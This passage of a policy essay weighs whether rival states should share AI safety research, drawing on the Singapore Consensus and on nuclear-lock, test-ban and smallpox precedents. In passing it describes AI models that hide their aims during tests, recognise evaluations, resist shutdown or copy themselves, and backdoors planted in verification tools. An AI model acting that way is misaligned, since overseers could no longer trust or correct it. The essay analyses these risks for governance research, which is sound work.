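- It may help the rival more than the sharer. A state in the lead has the most to fear from this, since it has more to teach.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate what AI hacking tools could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
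- It may give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

The first two risks affect the race differently. If a method makes both states' AI more capable by the same amount, neither improves its chance of winning, and the quantity *e* in the worked example stays at zero. But both states would reach dangerous systems sooner, a risk that a government would miss if it looked only at its lead over the rival.

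Bucknall and colleagues gave these ratings:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
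| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, based on general ideas in game theory and on examples. The authors describe no survey, scoring procedure or measurement, and they left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. A government can therefore use the table to help see where the dangers lie, but it can't determine from the table whether sharing is worthwhile.

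### Why protocols and verification score best

A protocol is a written procedure, such as a rule on which incidents a developer must report or how much risk it may accept before it has to stop. Protocols are the safest kind of research to share because they record what all the parties already know, so a rival learns little from them. Writing them also doesn't require access to anyone's AI.

The remaining danger is that a rival could use international standards for political advantage. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese participants have promoted standards that suit them at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Trade rules that favour international standards over national ones then let China justify imposing those standards on foreign companies. They regard such abuse as the exception.

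Verification is also relatively safe to share, for the related reason that it checks a claim one side has already made. Confirming that a rival trained its model on the dataset it named reveals much less than finding out what data it used, which would be espionage. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other photograph their territory from the air with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knows in advance how much the other will see.

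Rivals also have a reason to develop verification tools together, since neither would trust a tool the other had built alone. But a partner could build in a backdoor that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. They make an exception for some forms of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, because searching for a proof could reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about.

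Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that researchers use, is riskier to share because it has so many uses. Computers intended for safety experiments can also train more capable models, and shared software is a natural place to hide a backdoor. But partners who use the same machines are more likely to notice when one partner misuses them. Software for running tests is much less sensitive than the machines. The British institute has released a testing package called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has released one called Moonshot.

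Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, carry a less obvious risk. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers need techniques that bring out its best performance. One such technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which improved its results on many tasks. Some reasoning models now have this instruction built in. A rival that received a technique like this could use it the same day to get better results from the models it already has.

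Hinton's proposal centres on having the institutes share training methods that stop AI from seeking control, not protocols or verification. Sharing only protocols would carry very little risk for the members, largely because they would learn so little from one another. Verification mainly helps states that have agreed to limit something, which his plan does not ask of them. The training methods he wants shared are not among the four areas. Bucknall and colleagues do mention that a state could share a technique that reliably kept AI from copying and improving itself without human approval, provided that sharing it reduced the global risk and revealed no sensitive information, but they do not work out which techniques would meet those conditions.

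Protocols may still be a sensible place to start. Two governments cannot warn each other of serious AI incidents until they agree on what counts as one, and they cannot compare test results if they define unacceptable risk differently.

### Interpretability, weapons tests and computing checks

Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, also falls outside the four areas. It appeals to a network of institutes because it might expose a model that behaves well in tests while hiding other aims. If the institutes missed this failure, they could spread a bad technique. But sharing interpretability research might also help a rival build more capable models, because engineers who understand why a model makes mistakes are better placed to correct them.

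So far there is little evidence that interpretability research makes AI either safer or more capable. In 2025 the *Singapore Consensus* still listed as a research goal interpretability methods that find flaws better than studying a model's inputs and outputs. A year later some developers were using interpretability in their safety checks, but participants in the second meeting remained unsure how much it added. If researchers cannot yet show that it makes AI much safer, there is little reason to think that it already makes AI much more capable, though that could change quickly if the methods start to work.

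Interpretability researchers must examine a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine what it does. States want to keep these weights secret, and a detailed account of what researchers found inside a secret model would reveal something about it. However, researchers can develop their tools on open-weight models, which anyone can download. An institute could publish such a tool, and each government could then use it on its own secret systems. This fits Hinton's design well, although a tool that works on an open model may fail on a more advanced one. By one set of estimates in 2026, open-weight models were between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed models.

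Tests for knowledge of chemical and biological weapons can be risky to share. Hinton counts AI-designed viruses among the dangers that states have a common interest in preventing, and by 2026 several developers said that their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. But a good test has to cover the steps at which an attacker is likely to fail, and it has to include the right answers. Anyone who obtained the whole test would have a guide to the hard parts of making a weapon. Its scores are sensitive too, since someone who wanted a dangerous model could use them to check whether each new version was getting closer.

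Governments could share the less sensitive parts of their safety testing, such as how to design a test, how to judge the answers and what score should cause alarm. They might also run one another's tests without seeing them. The *Singapore Consensus* describes an arrangement in which the tester cannot inspect the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test. Engineers know how to build such systems in principle, but they still have to make them practical and decide how much access each kind of test requires. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could also begin with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements. Cooperating on these would be easier, but it would not address the dangers that gave the rivals a reason to cooperate.

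Tests for loss of control also need secrecy, even though they contain no recipe for a weapon. A published test may end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then pass because it has seen the questions. Some models can already recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Institutes that shared these tests would have to keep them from the AI systems as well as from outsiders.

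Checks on computing use come closest to revealing only how much computing was done. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, so states could, in principle, check compliance with a limit on training runs. A chip could produce a signed record of how much work it had done without revealing what the work was. Bucknall and colleagues think that research on such records is unlikely to advance AI capabilities. Inspectors who visited a data centre would learn more, including what hardware it contained and how its owners protected it. Building the record-keeping into chips could also require each side to disclose details of its chips, although some proposals avoid this because they don't depend on the chip's design.

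These methods are at an early stage, and a state could try to defeat them by tampering with the hardware. Even a perfect check would reveal strategically useful information, because the amount of computing used to train a model roughly indicates how capable it is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, hostile teams took fewer precautions when they knew each other's capabilities. A check on computing is therefore more useful alongside an agreement to limit training than as an exchange of information between states that are still racing.

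### What scientists in Singapore agreed to share

The *Singapore Consensus* came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people. The planning committee included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing and North American scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes. They took part as individuals, so their agreement did not commit their employers or governments.

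Participants came from 13 countries in May 2026, two more than the year before. The more important change was among the Chinese contributors, who in 2025 were mostly from universities and public research institutes. In 2026 they also included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Neither year's list of contributors includes anyone with a post in the US federal government.

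Both meetings identified "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors could sensibly share. The 2025 list includes some verification methods, risk-management standards, risk thresholds, certain tests of dangerous capabilities and records of serious incidents. It also carries a warning that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share. In 2026 the participants kept most of this list and added several items:

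- filters that remove child abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data
- ways of managing the risks of open-weight models
- hardware that lets states check each other's commitments
- common standards for AI agents that operate online, including ways to identify them

Most of the additions deal with misuse by people or with checking commitments. The areas of mutual interest named at the two meetings did not include a method for training AI not to seek control, but these areas were only examples.

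The meaning of "area of mutual interest" also changed. In 2025 it meant research that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. In 2026 it meant research with little downside for those who collaborate on it. The newer definition is easier to defend because it requires only that sharing have little downside, not that the sharer benefit. But a government won't take the trouble to share unless it gains something, even when the downside is close to zero.

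The agreement between the Singapore list and the ratings of Bucknall and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks, because the *Singapore Consensus* cites their paper as the source for several of its areas, and Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped to write both. The meetings add the participation of Chinese scientists, and later of Chinese companies, in a list that Western researchers had largely drawn up.

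Both lists support sharing with a comparison to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison works well for incident reports. A crash makes passengers nervous about flying, whoever built the plane, and an account of what went wrong helps the other company avoid the same fault without revealing how to build a better aircraft. A serious AI accident could likewise turn the public against AI everywhere.

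The comparison with aviation works less well for training methods. A state may fear a rival whose AI has become more dependable, whereas safer Airbus planes don't threaten Boeing's survival. Rival states also have no authority above them like the regulators that can ground both companies' aircraft. Finally, the aviation industry has survived its accidents and learned from them, but a loss of control over AI might not leave the same opportunity.

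### When control is the advantage

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that some people are suspicious of cooperation on AI because they think it can pose unacceptable risks to national security. A more specific objection is that control over AI is a strategic asset, so a state that shared its control methods would give away part of its lead even if those methods didn't make the rival's AI more capable. If two states have equally capable AI and only one can rely on its AI, that state has the advantage.

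Participants at the 2026 meeting in Singapore gave some support to this objection, probably unintentionally. They described doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to their use, and argued that safety research would help remove it. That is a good reason to fund the research, but also a reason not to share the results. The comparison with aircraft makers depends on shared research giving a rival only a minimal competitive edge, and a method that lets companies or armies use agents sooner gives more than that.

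As with risk compensation, the objection is strongest if the rival would hold back without the method. In the early 1960s, the United States nonetheless shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.

The objection also applies more to some methods than to others. A method that makes AI carry out complicated orders faithfully is useful to a military. A method that only stops AI from copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown is less useful, although it too makes a system easier to trust. Hinton's motherly AI might make a poor weapon if its care extended to the enemy's population, so a state could share that kind of method without strengthening a rival's military much.

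### Comparing kinds of research

In the table below, the benefit to the sharer is how much its own danger would fall if a rival adopted the research. The spillover and secrecy entries for protocols, computing checks, tests and shared infrastructure follow Bucknall and colleagues. All other entries, including those on benefits, are rough judgements based on the evidence above. The research that could help most against loss of control also has the least predictable spillover.

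| Type of research | Benefit to the sharer | Capability spillover | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and definitions of incidents | Small by itself, but makes warnings and comparable tests possible | Minimal | Very little, if the rules stay general |
| Checks on computing use | Indirect: makes agreements to limit training easier to trust | Minimal | Chip designs and data-centre security |
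| Filters for weapons content in training data | Less misuse by third parties; little effect on loss of control | Low or negative | Details of the dangerous material |
| Tests for chemical and biological weapons knowledge | Less misuse by third parties | Low to moderate, through techniques that bring out a model's abilities | Questions, answers and some scores |
| Tests for loss of control | Moderate: the rival may catch a dangerous system before release | Low to moderate, for the same reason | The test content, so that models cannot learn it |
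| Shared test software and computers | Indirect: makes other research easier | Low for software, higher for computers | Existing national systems |
| Interpretability | Possibly large, but unproven | Small so far, uncertain later | Findings about secret models, but not tools built on open ones |
| Training from human feedback | Moderate and incomplete | Large | Little, since the basic method is already public |
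| Oversight of AI that people can no longer judge | Possibly very large | Possibly large | Details of how the best models learn |
| Training AI not to seek control | Very large if it works | Unknown; differs from method to method | Details of the best models, but perhaps not the method |

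## What nuclear rivals shared, and what they withheld

Nobody yet has a reliable method for training AI not to seek control, so there is no record of rivals sharing one. The nearest precedents come from nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, and an accident or an unauthorised launch on either side could have destroyed both. They sometimes helped each other prevent this. At other times a nuclear power refused to help a rival, and in one case a government signed a treaty against a shared danger and secretly broke it.

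### Locks for warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right code, so a thief or a disobedient officer cannot use it. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, pressed for such locks after a trip to Europe in 1960, where he saw a lone young American soldier guarding nuclear bombs on allied aircraft. President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted.

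Accounts differ on how much the Americans told the Soviets. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who examined the case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), writes that it shared only the general concept. Even the concept was useful, because once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could stand between the person holding a weapon and its arming circuit, they could design one to fit their own warheads. They learned nothing about how an American warhead produces its explosion, where its lock was, or how to bypass it.

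In the terms of the race models, the lock made the rival safer and added almost nothing to its chance of winning. But Soviet planners also learned from the disclosure that many American weapons in Europe would be useless without codes, which gave them a reason to attack the people and radios that would send the codes.

The locks also made it politically easier for the United States to keep nuclear weapons on allied bases, an effect that resembles risk compensation. Members of Congress had objected to leaving the weapons there under such a light guard, and the locks addressed much of that objection. The Soviet Union built its own locks, but it might have done so without the American hint.

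RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites this episode as a reason the United States might want to make a competitor's AI safer. It then recommends a more cautious approach: avoiding technical matters and discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting. Yet the lock was a technical matter, and the United States could share it because the useful part was a simple idea. A few AI safety methods may be like that. RAND's advice makes more sense for the many methods whose useful part is in the details.

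### The hotline

The Cuban crisis also showed how slowly the two leaders communicated. Some of their messages took hours to deliver, and both governments resorted to broadcasting their replies. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which opened on 30 August.

Even a link as modest as the Washington-Moscow hotline could have exposed secrets, because both governments had to encrypt their messages without revealing how they protected their other communications. So they used a Norwegian cipher machine that anyone could buy. Each government made the key tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital.

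The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American warplanes over the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged US ship, not joining the fighting. But a hotline carries only what a government chooses to send. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Secrecy and embarrassment caused the delay, rather than a lack of equipment, and they could also keep the United States or China from reporting an incident through the AI channel the two countries announced in September 2026.

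### Detecting and measuring nuclear tests

In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva for seven weeks to work out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. At this Conference of Experts, they compared what they knew about the sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and ground tremors that explosions produce. They agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the site of suspicious tremors.

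The agreement did not last long. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, an American test in 1957. When the United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, the tremors were weaker than the experts had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. American physicists then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavern might muffle its signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans had raised these findings to escape a commitment. They also regarded stations and inspectors on Soviet soil as cover for spying.

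In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year with Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance, but still allowed tests underground. The scientists had helped to show which part of the problem the governments could settle without inspectors, but they could not make a government accept inspectors. Findings based on a single test also failed to hold up once there was more data. Similarly, an AI safety method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

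The Joint Verification Experiment took place thirty years later. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, because the Reagan administration doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet tests accurately. The Americans preferred to bury a cable close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the size of the explosion. The Soviets favoured seismic measurement.

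In August 1988, Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an American nuclear explosion at the Nevada Test Site. In September, American scientists did the same at a Soviet explosion near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The host country also measured each explosion, and both countries recorded the tremors at distant stations so that they could check the seismic estimates against readings taken beside the bomb.

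Letting a rival put a cable next to a warhead was risky because, in the first instants of an explosion, the cable could pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the warhead's design. The engineers added equipment to block those signals and let through only the data on the shock wave. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules for measuring each other's tests, and the treaty came into force that December.

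The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment is the best nuclear precedent for joint testing of AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were still building weapons against each other, but each measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, so neither had to take the other's word for the result. However, yield was a single number that both sides had already defined. An institute testing whether a rival's AI model would resist shutdown would first have to decide what to measure.

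### Securing Soviet warheads after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four countries, and the state that had paid their guards no longer existed. American officials feared that somebody would steal or sell a warhead. Under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the United States paid for secure railway wagons, warhead containers, fences and detectors, and for destroying missiles. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia. American and Russian weapons scientists, some of whom knew each other from the 1988 experiment, began to work together directly.

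Both sides kept their warhead designs secret. Russia also refused to let Americans into its most sensitive plants, so the two governments argued for years about how the United States could check what its money had bought. Some members of Congress complained that American aid freed Russian money for new weapons, a concern similar to risk compensation. Russia ended most of the joint security work in 2014, the year it annexed Crimea.

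The programme shows how much former enemies can do together when one is short of money and both fear the same thieves. It is weaker evidence of what states in a close race would do. American relations with China in the same decade, when China was catching up, are a harder test.

### Why the United States and China stopped

In the early 1980s, after Agnew had left Los Alamos, Chinese scientists let him tour their nuclear test site at Lop Nur, which no Westerner had seen. They asked him for American help with permissive action links. Siegfried Hecker recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Agnew took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. That reason was questionable. The treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them,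 but China had tested its first bomb in 1964. It also forbids giving anyone a nuclear weapon or control over one, but helping China with locks would have done neither. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had got help with the locks from Russia instead.

Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and visited China's weapons laboratories in 1994. He concluded that the Chinese relied on careful handling rather than design to keep their warheads safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive around the core goes off accidentally at a single point. His hosts were interested in working on weapons safety, and he recommended this work to Washington, along with basic science, the conversion of military laboratories to civilian work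 and better control of nuclear materials.

The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguarding materials. Officials from six government bodies supervised the American scientists' contacts. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

There was also a technical reason for caution. American advice on safe design might have helped China make its warheads lighter and smaller as well as safer, whereas a lock would have helped only to prevent unauthorised use. The Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. While the Americans were visiting the laboratory in Mianyang in October 1994, China tested a device at Lop Nur without telling them. A 2025 book by Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard,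 describes that test as a step towards the more advanced warheads that later let China put several on one missile. Another test, in July 1996, demonstrated an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. The same series of tests thus made Chinese warheads lighter, smaller and safer.

Within the permitted subjects, the two countries held workshops from 1996 and started joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting and tracking nuclear materials.

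The programme collapsed the next year because of a House of Representatives inquiry into whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 the committee, led by Christopher Cox, widened the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had shown the CIA in 1995 that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine warhead, and the committee concluded that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American weapons. In March 1999 the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

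A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah was more careful in its judgement. It found that China had obtained secret warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work, but that China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones. The panel also advised a separate assessment of the laboratories' contacts with China, because those contacts might be valuable for safety. Congress ignored that advice, and the Chinese government broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. Hecker writes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

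An attempt to repair the relationship in 2004 failed over the wording of a letter. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of China's weapons research, wanted the Department of Energy to confirm in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The official who sought approval for the letter got agreement that the cooperation had been legal, but not that it had benefited the United States. The letter mattered to the Chinese scientists because their own public had believed the Cox report's accusations. Even family and friends of the weapons programme's pioneers appeared to believe them, and the Chinese government then tried to repair the pioneers' reputations by giving them honours and medals at a well-publicised ceremony.

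Some work with China's civilian nuclear agencies survived. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive materials. In 2016 a Chinese training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing, with American help. Unofficial contacts also continued. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and dealt partly with nuclear terrorism. Experts from the two countries met at the training centre in July 2026. By then, rivalry had derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that co-hosted the meeting.

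Hecker helped to build the programme and regrets its loss, which may have biased his account. He argues that China developed its weapons mainly by its own efforts and that the United States gave up one of its few ways of learning about China's weapons programme. But he also thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapons than about how American laboratories train people and organise research, and China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories along similar lines. This supports the programme's critics, because a list of forbidden subjects would not have kept the visitors from learning such things. If national AI institutes exchanged staff, visitors could likewise learn how a rival runs its best laboratories, even if nobody mentioned a frontier model.

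### Simple ideas and complex technology

Ding's study compares American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. As Hatz (2025) summarises it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding found that the more complex a safety technology is, the more closely the two sides' experts have to work together to transfer it, and the more each side risks exposing sensitive information. The two sides will take that risk only if they trust each other a good deal.

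The cases above mostly fit. The Americans could convey the idea of a lock with hardly any contact. A system for tracking nuclear materials is not especially secret, but people have to learn how to run it, and by July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories to learn. Work on warhead safety would have needed the most trust, and it never began. With so few cases, though, it is hard to separate the effect of trust from the effects of everything else that changed. Russia in the 1990s was poor and friendly and had as much experience of nuclear weapons as the United States, while China was a rising power with much less experience.

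Sharing is easier with AI in one respect, because a state can copy software exactly, so an institute could send a rival a working tool instead of a description. But a training method may depend on unwritten choices about data and settings, and the recipient would have to adapt it to a model the sender has never seen. Hinton's institutes would work separately, which suits methods that resemble the lock, but if the method that finally works resembles warhead safety, they will need the close contact that the United States and China failed to sustain.

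### A shared danger that did not prevent cheating

Hinton expects states to cooperate against engineered viruses, because a virus can spread to the country that releases it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence against this view. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union, Britain and others. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It also encourages members to exchange biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful purposes, but it does not provide for routine inspections.

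The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines. They prepared plague and smallpox, which are contagious, as well as anthrax, which rarely spreads between people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

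Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans had secretly kept their own programme, and the convention gave them no way to check. Soviet planners also evidently thought that they could reduce the danger to their own side, for example by using contagious agents only against distant targets. A government might reason about AI in the same way, accepting that a loss of control would be terrible but trusting its own engineers to prevent one.

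The convention was an agreement on restraint, so a state could gain by cheating on it. A state has less to gain by cheating on an arrangement to share safety methods, since using a rival's method while continuing to race breaks no promise. The bigger worry for Hinton's network is that states could use civilian research as a disguise. Outsiders found it hard to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, and would find it at least as hard to tell whether a national institute was studying how to control a powerful model or how to build one. A 1992 plan for Russia, Britain and the United States to visit one another's biological sites broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

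### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these comparisons object that AI is software and hard to monitor, that private companies develop it, and that the world doesn't agree about its dangers the way it agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. These objections are sound, but they weaken some of the precedents much more than others.

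States could count missile silos by satellite, and making a warhead takes rare materials and large plants, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Mauricio Baker argues that states could still verify AI agreements about as well as nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips. Girish Sastry and colleagues note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controls on chips do little once somebody has released a trained model. These differences weaken the comparison with arms control, but they matter less for sharing research, since the United States did not need to count Soviet warheads before it talked about locks for nuclear weapons.

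A more serious problem for Hinton's argument is that people understood nuclear weapons accidents better than they understand AI failures. American designers defined one-point safety as less than one chance in a million that an accidental detonation would release nuclear energy equal to more than four pounds of TNT, and they could test a design against that figure. Soviet engineers could likewise check whether a lock stopped a weapon from arming. Nobody can yet state such a requirement for an AI system that might behave well only while people are testing it, so a government that received a method for preventing loss of control would have more trouble judging the method.

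Governments also owned the warheads, the laboratories and the secrets, so Kennedy could disclose the idea of the lock without asking a company that had invested in it. Many AI safety methods belong to companies instead, though a company can publish its methods without waiting for a government, which weapons laboratories could not do.

Hatz replies to critics that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because it supplies concepts, shows what is likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a fair reason to study the history. But if similarities and differences both count in favour of the comparison, nothing can count against it, and readers still need to know which precedents to rely on.

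The most reliable lessons from the nuclear case depend on how governments behave, not on what a warhead is made of. Rivals shared safety measures while they were still competing if the measure was simple, or if they could hide everything except the one fact that mattered. An unrelated scandal could end a useful exchange, and there is no reason to expect politicians to be calmer about AI. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents stated that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a simple measure because neither side had to disclose how its systems work.

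Toby Ord, whose study is among those Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that a leading AI project could not count on a long enough lead to leave safety work until the end. Such leaks also make withholding a safety method less useful, since a rival may obtain it anyway. But the rival would get it later, perhaps incompletely, and with no one to ask when it did not work.

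The precedents are least encouraging in how long they took. Fourteen years passed between the signing of the 150-kiloton treaty and the first joint measurement of a test. American and Chinese laboratories had been in contact for about twenty years before they jointly demonstrated a system for guarding nuclear materials. By contrast, the idea of the lock went from Agnew's trip to a public speech in about two years. If Hinton is right that a takeover could happen within 18 months, only simple exchanges like that one could begin soon enough to matter.

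## What scientific collaboration between rivals achieved

Rival states have also worked together outside weapons control, sometimes more closely than their weapons laboratories did. A World Health Organization (WHO) campaign wiped out smallpox in the 1970s with American money and Soviet vaccine. The Pugwash conferences have brought scientists from opposing blocs together since 1957 to discuss weapons in private. The United States and Russia share the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) passes safety reports among nuclear power station operators.

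| Collaboration | What members pooled | Who paid | What stayed secret | Result | Main strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | Vaccine, money, staff, case reports | WHO and voluntary donors, led by the United States; Soviet Union for most donated vaccine | Soviet work on smallpox as a weapon | No natural cases since 1977 | Shortage of money |
| Pugwash | Arguments and proposals | Mostly private donors at first | Who said what, and classified data | Some influence on arms treaties | Suspicion of its members and funder |
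| Space station | Modules, rockets, crews | Each partner for its own part, the United States the most | Details of hardware with military uses | A laboratory with a permanent crew since 2000 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| ITER | Components and know-how | European Union almost half, six other members about 9 percent each | Little | Unfinished | Cost and delay |
| WANO | Reports of faults, visiting reviewers | The operators | Most reports, from the public | Fast exchange of warnings; effect on accidents hard to measure | Gaps in what its reviews cover |

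### Smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked WHO's annual assembly to launch a worldwide campaign against smallpox and promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year. A similar proposal had failed in 1953. According to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*, the United States had thought it too expensive, and the Soviet Union had left WHO in protest. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) reports that even in 1958 the decision took intense diplomatic negotiations.

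The historian Erez Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that each superpower had its own reasons to join the smallpox campaign. The Soviet Union had ended smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year. It also resented WHO's malaria programme because it relied heavily on American money and gave Soviet experts no role. Washington saw the smallpox plan as a Soviet bid for influence, and for several years the campaign had at most $200,000 a year. President Johnson changed course in 1965. The malaria programme was failing, the Vietnam War was hurting America's reputation in poor countries, and he wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that the United States cooperated with others.

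Hinton expects fear of a common danger to bring rivals together, but in this case both rivals also wanted the prestige. Manela argues that WHO helped by taking credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. Hinton's national institutes would have no neutral body above them to take the credit, and a government might hesitate to adopt a method that its rival could boast about.

*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's history of the smallpox campaign, puts international spending from 1967 to 1979 at about $98 million, of which $34 million came from WHO's regular budget. Among governments, the United States contributed $25.0 million, Sweden $15.7 million and the Soviet Union $8.8 million. The Soviet figure understates the country's share because donors valued their vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, about half of what it cost an industrialised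 country to make. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion doses, more than four-fifths of all the vaccine countries donated. At production cost, those doses would have been worth between $51 million and $68 million, though some were donated outside the 1967-1979 period.

The United States could recover everything it spent on the smallpox eradication campaign within about two years of ending vaccination at home. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington think tank, puts total American spending on the campaign at $32 million, and the country had been spending $15 million to $20 million a year on domestic smallpox control. Governments still left the campaign short of money, as the theory of public goods would predict. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, the campaign's American director, Donald Henderson, warned that he could not pay for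 work there beyond April or May. According to WHO's history, his staff had to secure each voluntary contribution through personal and often repeated appeals. If governments hesitated to pay for the last few months of a campaign that was visibly succeeding, they may also be slow to fund AI safety research, which addresses a danger that many of them doubt.

The superpowers' leaders took little interest in the campaign once they had approved it, which gave health officials more freedom. Soviet officials had wanted a Russian to run the campaign, but a year later their delegate told Henderson that they had checked him out and would support him. When some Soviet vaccine proved faulty, Henderson raised the matter privately. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow shared the analysis of samples from the field. Henderson remembered the collaboration as almost free of friction, but Manela finds a more fragile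 relationship in the archives.

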